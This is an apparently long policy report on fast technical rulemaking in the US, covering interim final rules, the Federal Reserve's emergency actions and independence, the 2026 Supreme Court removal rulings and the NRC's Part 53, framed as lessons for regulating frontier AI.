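# How Governments Change Technical Rules Quickly, and What That Means for Frontier AI

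## Why technical rules change slowly, and how to judge a faster way

A technical rule is a binding standard that supplies details a statute leaves out, such as how much of a chemical a factory may emit, how often an airline must inspect a part, or what a food label must list. Legislatures usually pass a law that sets the aim and leave these details to an agency with scientists, engineers and lawyers on its staff. In 2025, US federal agencies issued 2,441 regulations and Congress passed 68 laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026).

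US agencies ordinarily make or change technical rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final rule. That can take years, and governments that needed to act sooner have used other methods. Some gave the job to independent agencies, whose heads the elected executive cannot direct or dismiss at will. Others declared emergencies and acted under looser standards, or wrote laws and treaties that let officials update a technical list without a new vote. Legislatures have also passed laws that expire unless renewed, and ministries have settled for informal agreements with companies. The choice among these methods now matters for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because developers replace them within months and a rule written for one generation may not suit the next.

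### From draft to courtroom

An agency can write a rule only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The Congressional Research Service says in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) that technical expertise is perhaps the main reason Congress delegates this power. It also notes the standing objection that the officials who write regulations are less directly accountable to voters than members of Congress are. Much of the rulemaking procedure exists to address that objection.

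Agency staff start by collecting data, estimating costs and writing a draft. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which governs most of the later steps, sets no deadline for this stage, and outsiders can rarely tell when it began. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, was preparing its 2009 report *Federal Rulemaking*, even the agencies it asked could provide little systematic data on how much time or staff any one rule had taken.

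The draft of a significant rule then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office inside the White House budget agency. Its staff check the comparison of costs and benefits, circulate the draft to other departments and ask whether it fits the President's policies. OIRA reviews each significant rule twice, first as a proposal and again in final form. This gives an elected president some control over unelected officials and provides a second check on the economic analysis. A review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, and it often leads to changes. Of 12 rules that GAO followed through OIRA, 10 were changed, 5 of them in the regulatory text itself. One change cut the time that makers of dietary supplements must keep reserve samples from three years to two.

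Next the agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and usually allows at least 30 days for comments. People who will have to follow the rule can point out what the drafters missed. Answering the comments takes longer than collecting them, because courts expect the agency to respond to every significant point. The agency also has limited room to revise the rule in response. If the final version differs too much from what the proposal led people to expect, a judge may strike it down for lack of notice.

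The agency publishes the final rule in the Federal Register with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The Congressional Review Act sets a 60-day delay for major rules, roughly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The delay gives companies time to adjust and Congress time to overturn the rule by joint resolution. But GAO's *Agencies and Congress Could Improve Implementation of 60-Day Delay for Major Rules* (2026) found that agencies published effective dates inconsistent with the 60-day delay for 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025.

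The last stage is litigation. A court can strike down a rule that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's powers, violates the Constitution or skipped a required procedure. It can also order an agency to act when the agency has delayed unreasonably. The law professor Richard Pierce thinks this stage explains most of the delay in the earlier ones. Agencies write with judges in mind from the first draft. The APA requires a "concise general" statement of basis and purpose, but Pierce (2012) recounts in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that judges came to demand so much detail that the statement in a major rulemaking runs to hundreds of pages.

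All of this also applies to amending or repealing a rule, so an agency that discovers its rule was a mistake must repeat the whole process to change it.

A US statute needs both houses of Congress to agree on one text and, normally, the President's signature. Congress can pass one in days when majorities want it, as it did with pandemic relief in March 2020, but it usually never gets round to technical updates. A British statutory instrument is much quicker than either a US statute or a US agency rule. A minister makes it under a power in an Act of Parliament, and under the most common procedure it stands as law unless one of the Houses objects within 40 days. By convention, the minister lays it before Parliament at least 21 days before it takes effect. More sensitive instruments need a vote of approval. Parliament can hardly ever amend the text and almost never rejects it. No general law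 requires the minister to consult the public, although many individual Acts do. (The European Union's delegated acts work in a similar way.) The British process is faster largely because the minister has to do less than US courts require of an agency.

### How slow is slow?

Legal scholars use the term "ossification" for the complaint that US rulemaking procedure has become too burdensome. In the best-known version, from 1992, Thomas McGarity argued that judges, presidents and Congress had each added requirements since the mid-1970s, until agencies took far too long to regulate or gave up trying.

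Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 rules from the Department of the Interior, which runs national parks, public lands and wildlife protection. They counted the days between proposal and final rule from 1950 to 1990. Before 1976, the department finished about 80 percent of its proposals within 200 days and 90 percent within a year. After that, it finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to reach 90 percent.

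Rulemaking did slow down a lot, but Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was weak. The department completed 88 percent of its proposals in the later period, compared with 89 percent in the earlier one, and very few took the five years that had alarmed McGarity. They conceded that they could not count the proposals that officials were deterred from making.

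Pierce replied that they had started measuring too late and looked at the wrong rules. He estimated the length of the hidden stage before a proposal from a study by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, which traced 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. Those rules took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Applying that ratio to the Interior Department, Pierce estimated that rules that seemed to take two years had really taken six to eight.

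That is a stretch, because air toxics standards are about as technical and bitterly contested as rules get, and nothing suggests that a routine national park rule needs the same preparation. Pierce makes a better point when he writes that nobody who believes in ossification thinks it affects every rule, only the hundred or so each year that carry high stakes. The Interior data offer some support for this. After 1973, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary proposals within a year, but fewer than 60 percent of those under the Endangered Species Act, which involve harder science and stronger opposition from landowners.

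Estimates of how long major rules take across the whole government vary widely because people count differently. A Cato Institute study of 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 put the median at 401 days, counting from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of rules in preparation. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reported that the advocacy group Public Citizen, counting from the same listing, found about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA. Some of the gap is probably because very long cases raise an average but not a median. In the Cato Institute sample, 46 percent of rules took less than a year, but the four from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took a decade on average. The sample also included 22 rules that agencies had issued with no proposal; without them, the median rises to 440 days. GAO, which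 tried to count from the true beginning, found an average of about four years for 16 rules, with a range from one year to nearly 14.

A regulator of a hazardous and contested technology should expect its rules to be among the slowest to finish. The typical major rule is a poor guide to how long they will take, because many major rules adjust payments in programs such as Medicare, whose agency needs little more than a year to finish a rule.

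But agencies can move quickly under this procedure. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, the Obama administration finished 61 major rules under its new banking and health insurance laws. The Cato Institute paper takes this as proof that regulators can hurry when the White House wants them to, and that much is surely right. The paper also argues that hurried rules come with worse analysis.

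Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, examined economically significant rules proposed from 2007 to 2010. Agencies that brought lawyers, economists and subject experts together from the start worked faster. Each additional type of specialist on the core team was associated with a drop of more than 30 percent in the days to completion. However, the faster rules appeared more likely to be struck down when challenged. A reduction of one standard deviation in the time taken was associated with a rise of more than 7 percentage points in the chance that a court set aside at least part of the rule. This is a correlation, and the rules a president rushes through may also be the ones opponents fight hardest. Still, a rule should not count as fast if a court later strikes it down.

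### The way round: good cause and interim final rules

The APA has always had exceptions to its notice-and-comment requirements. Some cover whole subjects, such as the exception for military and foreign affairs, which the Commerce Department has invoked for export rules. The most important is the good cause exception, which lets an agency skip prior notice and comment when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In practice, agencies cite "impracticable" when a deadline is too close, "unnecessary" for technical corrections or where Congress has already dictated the content, and "contrary to the public interest" in emergencies. They often cite more than one of these grounds.

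To change a rule quickly, an agency usually issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and invites comments afterwards. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of April 2010, for example, the Interior Department used one to tighten safety requirements for offshore drilling.

Judges decide whether an agency had good cause to skip notice and comment, and they have been inconsistent about how closely they review its reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2016) collects the cases. One court accepted the threat of further attacks after September 11 as a reason to skip notice when changing the rules on revoking pilots' certificates. A statutory deadline alone is usually not enough, and neither is an agency's unsupported prediction of harm. In a case about weekly limits on the sale of navel oranges, which officials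 could not set a month ahead, an appeals court let the Agriculture Department skip the 30-day wait but not the comments, because growers could comment at the weekly meeting.

Between 2003 and 2010, agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without a proposal, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012). They cited good cause for 77 percent of those major rules. GAO reviewed 123 of the major rules issued without a proposal and found that agencies had asked for comments on 77. Agencies later issued follow-up rules for 51 of the 77, and in 31 cases they changed the text, mostly in response to the comments. They issued nothing further for the other 26, including a rule defining "pre-existing condition" for health insurance. That rule drew 4,627 comments, to which the agencies published no reply.

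GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) returns to the question, reviewing 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025 that had no prior proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of these, or 71 percent. They asked for comments on 115 and received some on 109. They later issued a final rule for 52, and in 49 of those they documented how they had considered the comments. The other 64 had no follow-up.

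GAO reports that requests for comment rose from 63 to 99 percent, but it is hard to know how much of this was a real increase because the two samples differed. The earlier sample covered every kind of major rule issued without a proposal, including many whose content Congress had fixed. The later sample consisted of interim final rules, which include a request for comments more or less by definition. Agencies followed up on about two-thirds of the rules on which they had requested comments in the first sample, and on fewer than half in the second. This is partly because 30 of the later rules governed a pandemic loan scheme for small businesses that ended within about a year, leaving little to finalize. Even so, interim rules often become permanent in practice.

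During the pandemic, agencies used the exception more often, and a smaller share of their rules included economic information. In 2020 they issued 45 major rules by the fast routes that GAO studied, up from between three and ten a year before the pandemic. Only a third of the interim final rules that responded to COVID-19 included information on their economic effects, compared with 93 percent of those issued before the emergency.

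### Four tests

Anyone judging a faster procedure has to weigh its speed against how well it corrects errors, resists capture, and stays democratically accountable, because a faster procedure is easy to design if speed is all that matters.

Speed is the time from when a regulator has good reason to act to when a new rule binds someone, so the evidence for it is a set of dates. The starting date is often missing, as Pierce's dispute with the Interior study shows. A procedure that looks quick from proposal to publication may hide years in which the rule waited to be proposed.

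Error correction is how soon a regulator notices a mistaken rule and changes it, whether the rule was too strict or too lax. Revisions are evidence of error correction, especially when the regulator explains them. In September 2009 the Department of Homeland Security issued an interim rule on screening air cargo. After receiving comments, it dropped two requirements and lowered the cost in August 2011, so the correction took nearly two years. A lack of revisions is harder to interpret, because the rule may have been right or nobody may have checked. So it also matters whether the regulator collected data on the rule's effects, set a date for review, or had to renew the rule to keep it in force.

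Capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates, or of a political patron, instead of its public purpose. An industry's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because the industry may be right. Better evidence would be a text that the regulated company drafted, a decision that overrode the agency's own technical staff without explanation, or an exemption that fits a single firm. In 2012 the EPA used an interim final rule to let makers of heavy diesel engines sell engines that failed its standards if they paid a penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court found that the rule's purpose was "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices" and rejected the EPA's claim of good cause. The most convincing sign that a regulator resists capture is a decision that hurt a powerful company or annoyed a president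 and was not reversed. Conflict-of-interest rules and published meeting records help, but they show only that someone considered the problem.

Democratic accountability is the ability of the public and its elected representatives to find out who made a rule and why, and then to reverse it or replace the people responsible. A power that somebody has used is better evidence of accountability than one that exists only in law. For instance, Congress can overturn any rule under the Congressional Review Act, but a president can veto the resolution, so the power is effective mainly when a new president dislikes rules issued late in a predecessor's term.

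The tests can conflict within a single step. White House review provides accountability by making unelected officials answer to an elected president, but it is also the obvious way for a president to do a favor for a friend.

### Why anyone accepts a rule

The last two tests rest on legitimacy, which means that people accept a rule as rightfully made because of who made it, how they made it or how well it works. Among political scientists who study the European Union, Fritz Scharpf distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from the people's say in a decision, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from its results. Vivien Schmidt later added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between. GAO gives much the same reasons for public comment, which it says makes agencies more accountable, treats the people affected fairly and produces better rules.

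An ordinary US rule draws a little on each source. A fast one usually has to rely mainly on one and draw less on the others. An emergency health rule that arrives in time can earn acceptance through its results, even if nobody outside the government expected it. Pierce describes an extreme case from the nineteenth century. Steamboat boilers kept exploding, and in 1852 Congress set up a board of inspectors with power to write safety rules and license operators. The board had to give reasons for its actions, but it did not have to hold hearings, and no federal court could review what it did. Within five years it had taken the steps needed to reduce the number of explosions. Anyone could count explosions, which helped the board gain acceptance. Where the harm is rare, delayed or disputed, a regulator has no such count to show, so acceptance depends more on the fairness of the process.

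Speed can also help an elected leader carry out a mandate at the expense of careful procedure. In 2025 President Trump, newly elected on a promise to deregulate, told agencies to repeal certain rules without notice and comment wherever the good cause exception allowed. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) describes a memo from that October in which Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of OIRA, complained of the "ossification of the regulatory process". Clark cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions, and to 14 for the repeal of rules that agencies judged unlawful on their face, but he did not shorten it for new restrictions. A voter who wanted fewer rules might well call this democracy working as it should. But Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, worried about the loss of "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and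 accountability", the GW Regulatory Studies Center reports.

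## The Federal Reserve: fast decisions by an independent body

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. It sets short-term interest rates, lends to banks that run short of cash, and writes and enforces many of the rules that banks follow. It can change an interest rate in an afternoon without asking the President or Congress. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of legal protection that had kept presidents from dismissing the heads of most independent agencies, but it upheld the Fed's protection on the same day.

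### Who decides, and who can stop them

A Board of Governors in Washington supervises the Federal Reserve's twelve regional Reserve Banks, which are owned by commercial banks. The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional presidents, who serve in rotation.

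The President nominates the governors and the Senate confirms them. Their terms last 14 years and one ends every two years, so a president can count on filling two seats in four years, and usually fills more because many governors leave early. A president can dismiss a governor only "for cause", and no president tried to do so until August 2025. Each regional bank's directors appoint its president, with the Board's approval. The Fed covers its expenses with the interest on its bonds and normally sends any surplus to the Treasury, so Congress cannot punish a rate decision by cutting the Fed's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that the Fed works "at a deliberate remove from the ordinary political process".

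Congress directs the Fed by statute to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Fed itself decided what stable prices meant in numbers, announcing a target of 2 percent inflation in 2012. The chair testifies to both houses twice a year. The committee has published minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts after five years. Much of this is custom, while the law requires a record of votes and reasons in an annual report.

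### March 2020, day by day

On March 3, 2020, as the coronavirus spread and share prices fell, the committee cut its target for the overnight interest rate by half a percentage point, to between 1 and 1.25 percent. Its next scheduled meeting was two weeks away. All ten sitting members voted for the cut.

Investors soon began to sell even US government bonds, which they normally buy in a panic. On March 12 the New York Reserve Bank offered bond dealers $1.5 trillion in short-term loans over two days. On Sunday, March 15, the committee met again and cut the rate by one percentage point, to between zero and 0.25 percent. It promised to buy at least $700 billion of government and mortgage bonds. Loretta Mester, president of the Cleveland Reserve Bank, dissented because she wanted a smaller cut. The Board also set reserve requirements to zero, effective March 26. The requirements had obliged banks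 to keep up to 10 percent of checking deposits in cash or at the Fed.

On March 17 the Board announced two emergency lending programs, one to buy commercial paper (the short-term debt that companies use to meet payrolls) and one to lend to bond dealers. It announced another to support money market funds on March 18. On March 19 the Fed extended dollar credit to nine more foreign central banks. On March 23 it dropped the limit on its bond purchases and said it would buy corporate bonds, which it had not done even in 2008. The President signed Congress's main relief law on March 27.

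Much of the effect came from the announcements themselves. Borrowing costs for large companies began to fall soon after March 23, though the Fed bought nothing under its corporate bond program until May 12 and never held more than about $14 billion under it.

On April 1, 2020, the Board eased the supplementary leverage ratio, which requires the largest banks to hold capital against all their assets, however safe. Banks' holdings of government bonds and deposits at the Fed were growing, and the ratio discouraged them from taking on more. The Board let bank holding companies exclude both from the calculation until March 31, 2021. Large banks lobbied for an extension, but the Board refused and the easing expired as scheduled.

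The Fed made these changes quickly through different legal routes. The committee does not treat an interest rate as a rule that needs notice and comment. It votes on the rate, and the Fed then adjusts the interest it pays on banks' deposits. Reserve requirements are rules, but a 2006 law gives the Board standing authority to set the ratio anywhere from zero to 14 percent, and the Board changed it through an interim final rule. It used another interim final rule for the leverage ratio.

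Without an emergency, the Fed can be as slow as any agency. When the easing lapsed in March 2021, the Board said it would soon seek comment on a lasting fix. It published a proposal in June 2025 and finished the rule that November.

### Emergency lending, before and after 2010

The lending programs relied on section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, an emergency power added in 1932. It lets the Fed lend beyond the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances", normally if at least five governors vote for it. In 2008 the Board used it to support the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns and then to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Many in Congress concluded that unelected officials had spent public money to rescue particular firms and their creditors.

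The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 narrowed this power. The Fed may now use it only to lend through a program with "broad-based eligibility", so it cannot design a loan for one failing company. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers, and it must take enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses. The Treasury Secretary must approve each program in advance, and the Board must report the details to Congress within seven days. Congress told the Board to write rules for these requirements as soon as practicable, and the Board took until November 2015 to do so.

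Ben Bernanke, Timothy Geithner and Henry Paulson, who had managed the 2008 rescue, warned in *Firefighting* (2019) that such limits would leave the country less able to stop the next panic. The response in March 2020 does not support that warning, at least for a panic that hits everyone at once. The Treasury approved programs as fast as the Fed could design them, and it put up money to absorb losses. But this depended on a willing Treasury Secretary. In November 2020 the Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, declined to extend several programs past the end of the year and asked for the unused money back. The Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep the programs, then returned the money. That December, Congress passed legal limits on restarting them.

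Mnuchin, an elected president's appointee, had overruled the central bank during a pandemic. Whether or not he was right, the check Congress added in 2010 worked, and the Fed kept full control of interest rates throughout.

### The inflation mistake of 2021

In March 2021 the committee's median forecast was for prices to rise 2.4 percent in 2021 on the measure the Fed uses. They rose more than 5 percent. Inflation on the better-known consumer price index reached 4.2 percent in April 2021, 7 percent in December and 9.1 percent in June 2022.

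For most of 2021 the committee called the rise in inflation largely "transitory", kept its rate near zero and bought $120 billion of bonds a month. Some economists disagreed early and loudly. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, warned in February that the government's stimulus could set off inflation not seen in a generation. On November 30 the chair, Jerome Powell, told senators it was time to retire the word "transitory". The committee first raised rates on March 16, 2022, ten months after the government published the April inflation figure.

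The committee then raised rates 11 times in 16 months, including four consecutive increases of three-quarters of a point, and reached a range of 5.25 to 5.5 percent in July 2023. By then consumer price inflation was close to 3 percent, and unemployment had barely risen.

The committee could legally have raised rates on any day of 2021, but its own commitments made it slower to act on new evidence. In August 2020 it had adopted a strategy of letting inflation run somewhat above 2 percent after years below it, and a month later it pledged to hold rates near zero until the labor market had fully recovered. It also wanted to wind down its bond purchases before raising rates, which added months. Such commitments are useful because a promise to keep rates low encourages people to borrow now.

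How much harm the delay did is less certain. Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), traced most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages, none of which an earlier rate rise would have fixed. They found that the overheated labor market mattered more later. The European Central Bank, which started raising rates only in July 2022, made much the same misjudgment.

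The Fed took ten months from the first clear evidence to start correcting a very public error, and about two years to bring inflation most of the way down. It was slower to change its strategy, which it reviews roughly every five years, and kept the plan to make up for past low inflation until August 2025. The Senate confirmed Powell for a second term by 80 votes to 19 in May 2022, when inflation was above 8 percent.

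### Silicon Valley Bank

The Fed's record as a bank supervisor is weaker. Silicon Valley Bank, a Fed-supervised bank that served technology start-ups, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when the Fed raised interest rates. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day. That weekend the Board, with the Treasury's approval, used section 13(3) again to offer loans to any bank on easy terms.

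Michael Barr, the governor in charge of supervision, published the Fed's own review on April 28. He first blamed the bank's managers and then the Fed. Examiners had not grasped how exposed the bank was, and when they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them fast enough. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Fed staff had spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action but never delivered it.

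Barr also blamed policy. In 2018, after lobbying by Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, and others, Congress freed many mid-sized banks from the strictest rules. The law left the Fed some discretion over banks of this size, and in 2019 the Fed used it to loosen the rules further. Under the older liquidity rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022. Staff told the reviewers that supervisors had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Becker also sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, whose examiners supervised Silicon Valley Bank.

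This looks like capture, but the evidence is mixed. Reserve Bank directors have no part in supervising individual banks, and the review did not find that Becker had interfered. The softer approach came from a statute and from an elected president's appointees, who had defended it openly. It could just as well be an ordinary policy choice that turned out badly. The review does establish that the Fed's independence did not make its examiners firm.

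The review itself counts in the Fed's favor, since it appeared within seven weeks, criticized the Fed by name and was released with confidential supervisory documents. But Barr was judging a predecessor's policies while proposing stricter ones. Michelle Bowman, another governor, objected that one Board member had produced the report and that the others had not reviewed it before publication. She argued that the Fed should hire an outside reviewer.

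### Does independence lower inflation?

Economists favor independent central banks because elected governments have trouble making believable promises of low inflation. A government that has made this promise is tempted to cut interest rates before an election, since a surprise cut raises employment for a while. Workers and firms learn to expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general logic in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A central banker who does not face voters has less reason to break the promise, so people are more likely to believe it.

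The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers ranked 16 rich countries by the legal independence of their central banks from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation. Independence showed no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation didn't seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

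Sixteen countries is a small sample, and Germany and Switzerland may have had both independent banks and low inflation because their voters hated inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that a politically strong financial industry explains both independence and low inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared up to 72 countries in 1992 and found that legal independence predicted lower inflation in rich countries but not in poor ones. In poor countries, how often the head of the central bank lost the job was a better predictor, which suggests that legal protection helps only where governments obey the law.

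Turkey is the clearest recent case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut rates as prices rose, and annual inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. The pandemic and energy prices explain some of this increase, but other countries faced both and had far lower inflation. The evidence as a whole supports keeping interest rate decisions independent of presidents, though the statistical studies alone are not conclusive.

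The democratic objection is harder to answer with data. Higher interest rates put some people out of work, and buying mortgage bonds helps homeowners, yet voters cannot remove the officials who make these choices. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts in *Unelected Power* (2018) that independence is legitimate only under certain conditions, chiefly that legislators can state a clear goal and the public can check whether officials meet it. Monetary policy meets these conditions well because inflation is as easy to check as steamboat explosions were, but bank supervision meets them poorly because examiners work in secret.

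### Two rulings on June 29, 2026

The legal question began with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and wrote that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld this restriction on dismissing FTC commissioners.

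In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices ruled for the President and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one President. He argued that officers who use that power are the President's deputies, and that a President who cannot dismiss them cannot answer to voters for what they do. He also cited the First Congress, which in 1789 treated dismissal as part of the President's power. The 1935 Court had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that a commission that writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies is executing the law.

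Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution does not mention dismissal. Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 ruling to create agencies, and Sotomayor argued that they gave those agencies wide powers because no president would fully control them. The other safeguards fail without protection from dismissal. A law can reserve seats for the minority party, but a president can then dismiss the people who hold them. The FTC by then had two commissioners, both Republicans.

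Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, shared part of this worry. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, and all of that power now passed to the President. A company out of favor might escape action by one agency and then face it from another. Congress could take the powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so it may take two-thirds of each house to recover what a simple majority gave away. Gorsuch wanted courts to limit what Congress can delegate, which would threaten fast rulemaking by any agency.

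The Fed's case began in August 2025, when Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs to 2038. A housing official had accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed. Cook denied it and said the real issue was a refusal to bow to political pressure over interest rates (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*). The Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the lawsuit continues. Chief Justice Roberts held that courts can review a dismissal "for cause", that the cause must be substantial, and that a governor must first see the evidence and have a chance to reply. A social media post reading "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not count as notice. The Court did not decide whether mortgage fraud would be sufficient cause, and Trump may try again with proper notice.

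The majority also declared the Fed's protection constitutional, although the government had not challenged it. Roberts argued that the Fed continues the tradition of the national banks Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Congress kept both banks largely free of the President's control because the founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin the nation's credit.

The historical case for treating the Fed as an exception is weak. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks neither officially set monetary policy nor regulated other banks, and that the Fed's designers had copied Germany's central bank. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority against the FTC, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Sotomayor asked why the founders' fear of political interference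 should protect only monetary policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's reason is probably more candid. He said any doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. The evidence on inflation makes his worry sensible, but other agencies could make similar claims about their own work.

So far the Fed has used its protection. In June 2026, the month after Kevin Warsh became chair, it voted 12–0 against the rate cut that Trump was demanding (Kuttner, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*, 2026). In September it raised rates for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*, 2026). But its accountability to the public may be weakening. Raw Story's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* (2026), which retells New York Times reporting, describes Warsh as holding fewer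 votes on rates and disclosing far less than earlier chairs. A chair can do this without breaking a law because so much of the Fed's openness is custom.

### What Congress can still build

Congress can no longer count on being able to protect members of a federal commission from dismissal if the commission writes and enforces rules for private companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. These include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of whose members Trump had already dismissed in 2025. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad". The opinion may even affect protections for ordinary civil servants, a question the Court left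 open. The Court also did not say what happens to rules that these commissions have already issued, and the law firm Paul Weiss expects companies to challenge some of them.

Congress has little room to get around the ruling by giving the Fed a new regulatory job. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest that Congress could give the Fed powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Even the Fed's existing bank regulation is less protected in practice than its decisions on interest rates. A 2025 executive order extended White House review to many independent agencies and exempted the Fed's monetary policy, but not its regulation of banks.

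Other exceptions would need their own historical basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for a founding-era equivalent, which a regulator of a modern technology is unlikely to have. The Court left room for bodies without executive power and cited an older case that separated investigating and informing from enforcing. Congress might therefore be able to protect an expert body that tests products and publishes the results, as long as another agency gives the orders. That is uncertain, since Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents, among the agencies at risk. The ruling does not bind the states, which can still set up independent regulators under their own constitutions.

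Congress can also make an agency harder for a president to control without protecting its members from dismissal. It can require a quorum, so that a president who dismisses too many members leaves the commission unable to act. It can require a supermajority that includes at least one member of the other party, though this works only if the President keeps such members in place. The Senate can refuse to confirm replacements. These measures all work by blocking decisions, and the Congressional Research Service warns that an agency might lose its ability to act quickly, or at all. The Fed could cut rates on a Sunday night because its members were secure in their jobs and needed only a simple majority.

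## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission: an independent agency ordered to hurry

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Congress created it in 1974, when it split up an older agency that had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. For about fifty years the law protected them from dismissal much as it protects the Fed's governors, but they often took years to make decisions.

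### Seven years to write Part 53

Every commercial reactor operating in the United States uses ordinary water as its coolant, and the NRC wrote its licensing rules for such reactors. A company whose design used gas or molten salt as the coolant had to ask for exemptions from requirements that did not fit the design. In January 2019 Congress told the NRC to write rules suitable for any kind of reactor by the end of 2027. The resulting rules are called Part 53, after their place in the federal rulebook.

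The commissioners wanted the rule sooner, and in October 2020 they asked their staff for a final version by October 2024. The staff sent a draft to the agency's outside safety experts in September 2022 and a very similar one to the commissioners on March 1, 2023. The commissioners took a year to decide, and on March 4, 2024, they approved part of the draft, dropped one of its two alternative frameworks and ordered changes to the rest. Utility Dive reported that the staff needed six months to carry out the commissioners' 15 instructions. The NRC published the proposal on October 31, 2024, allowed 60 days for comments and later extended the deadline. The commissioners approved the final rule on March 25, 2026, and it took effect on April 29.

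That was more than a year ahead of Congress's deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). But Congress had allowed almost nine years, and the agency missed its own target by 17 months. Some of the delay arose because Congress wanted rules that set safety requirements without prescribing how to meet them. Both the commissioners and their staff had trouble doing this, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*.

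Part 53 was slow because of drafting, a year of deliberation by commissioners who were secure in their jobs, and notice and comment, not because any president held it up. The White House did not review NRC rules until 2025, and it spent only 26 days on the final version of this one. Independence doesn't shorten drafting, deliberation, or notice and comment, which is why the Fed is also slow when it writes an ordinary banking rule.

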